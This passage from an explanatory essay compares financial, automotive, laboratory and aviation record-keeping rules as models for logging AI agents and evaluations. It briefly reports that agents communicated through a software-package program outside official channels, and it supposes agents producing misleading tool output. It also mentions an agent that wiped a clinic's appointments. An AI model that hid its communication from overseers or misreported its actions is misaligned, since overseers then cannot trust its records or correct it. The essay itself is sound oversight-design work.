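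The rule also makes it harder for a firm to withhold its electronic records. An executive or an outside company must have access to them and promise the regulator in writing to hand them over if the firm doesn't. AI providers could give an independent custodian the same duty for encrypted test records, so that the provider wouldn't have sole control of them in a dispute with an evaluator.

The largest failures under the rule involved messages that never reached the storage because employees discussed business in texts and WhatsApp chats on their own phones. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that it had often failed to search employees' personal devices when answering the agency's subpoenas. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total for similar failures.

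The fines show that the SEC enforces the rule, but also that many of the largest firms failed to follow it for years. Unalterable storage didn't help, because it protects only what people put into it. OpenAI's agents likewise communicated through a program meant for distributing software packages. A rule that covered only an agent's official messages would have missed most of that communication, so an AI version should cover every place where one agent can write and another can read. Fines can persuade a bank to police its employees' phones but have no obvious effect on an agent, so the agent's provider would also have to block any channels the provider doesn't record.

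### What vehicle recorders leave out

Event data recorders in cars store very little. They keep the last few seconds of driving data in memory and save them when a crash occurs. A 2006 US rule doesn't require carmakers to install a recorder, but if they do, it must store a fixed set of values, such as speed, braking and seat belt use. For most of the values from before a crash, the rule requires five seconds of data at two samples a second, or about 10 samples. In December 2024, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, increased this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or about 200 samples, for new cars from 2027 at the earliest.

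These few values can help settle a specific dispute. After drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA examined recorders from 58 crashes and reported in August 2010 that 35 showed no braking. This was strong evidence that many of the drivers hadn't pressed the brake. But the recorder gets its data from the car's own electronics, so a fault there could in principle affect both the car and the record, a weakness that also matters for AI.

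Under a 2015 US law, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read them. A 2006 US rule requires manufacturers to make sure a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. A similar duty for AI providers would spare investigators from decoding a proprietary log format.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, applies to cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records events such as:

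- the driver or the system switching automated driving on or off
- the system asking the driver to take over, and why
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision
- a serious fault in the system or the car.

Each entry contains the event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to the second. The regulation doesn't require video, sensor data or the car's location. The entries are mainly meant to establish whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment, and a short list of events is enough for that. Keeping the list short also saves memory and reveals less about where people go.

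An approval authority checks the storage system before carmakers can sell the model. The regulation requires protection against manipulation, and the data must survive a crash of a specified severity. Access and retention depend on national law. In Germany, for example, the usual retention period is six months, or three years after an accident. Few of these cars are on the road, so there is little public evidence of how well the system works in real investigations.

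An agent could have a similar control log. At the clinic, it would record when the agent started a task, when it gained permission to change appointments, who approved this, and when a member of staff took over. The log would help show whether the agent or a receptionist was in charge when the hundred appointments disappeared, without storing any patient's complaint. It wouldn't show which command or sentence led to the mistake, so the clinic would still have to log the agent's commands.

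The crash trigger would be harder to copy. A car can detect a collision within milliseconds, but the clinic didn't notice its loss until the next morning. An agent's recorder would need to save data before certain actions, such as deleting many records at once, rather than after damage is noticed.

### How the frameworks compare

The table adds aviation's recorders and investigation rules, and the Five Safes that statistical offices use.

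| Framework | Collection | Integrity | Access | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Some log during use; the company chooses the events | General duty to protect documents | The company decides | The company's policy |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 | Security events | Users can't delete logs of their own activities; hashing suggested | Authorised staff | The company's policy |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Six kinds of information about each chosen event | Good, but the strongest measures are optional | Authorised staff and assessors | The organisation sets it |
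| Good Laboratory Practice | All raw data from a study | Corrections leave the original visible; a quality unit checks | Archivist controls it; regulators can inspect | Usually two to five years in the US |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Nothing beyond what other rules require | Time-stamped audit trail | The FDA can inspect and copy | As long as the underlying record |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | All business communications and listed records | Unalterable storage or a full audit trail | Regulators, with a written promise of access | Three or six years for most records |
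| Vehicle recorders | A short, fixed list | Protection against tampering and crashes | The owner, or as national law provides | Overwritten, or as national law provides |
| Aviation | Continuous flight data and cockpit sound | Crash-resistant recorders; investigators take custody | Independent investigators, with limits on publication | Overwritten unless someone stops the recorder |
| Statistical-office rules | Not covered | Not covered | Approved people and projects, secure rooms, checked results | Not covered |

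No single framework covers all four subjects well. GLP and Part 11 together come closest for AI tests. For ordinary conversations, the statistical-office rules are the best model for access, and Regulation 157 shows how much a log can leave out if it has one narrow purpose.

All of these frameworks have trouble with a system that can act on its own records. In animal research, the subject can't alter the records. Finance and IT security do expect people to tamper with records, and their technical barriers would also stop many agents. But those barriers protect a record only after someone has written it. An agent with permission to use a tool can use it to produce misleading output, which the recorder would then store unchanged. Evaluators therefore need an independent record of effects, such as the state of the files after each command, to compare with what the agent reported.

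The frameworks also assume that a person can read the records. Take a run of 2 million tokens, at roughly 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

```
2,000,000 × 0.75 = 1,500,000 words
1,500,000 / 250  = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours
```

Reading 10,000 such runs would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full-time for a year. A quality unit would have to leave most of the reading to AI systems, which make mistakes of their own. It could measure some of these by planting known faults in copies of transcripts. If an AI reader finds all of 100 planted faults, it probably misses fewer than 3 per cent of faults of that kind:

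```
0.97^100 ≈ 0.05
```

The result applies only to faults that someone thought to plant, so people would still have to read a random sample of unaltered transcripts.

The frameworks also don't address how to keep the test itself secret from the AI provider. GLP can require a written study plan and open the full records to inspectors because a rat's reaction to a drug doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer has read the plan. But a model's score can depend on whether its provider has seen the test, so an AI version of the archivist would have to store the questions and answer keys separately from the transcripts and remove them from any record that goes back to the provider.
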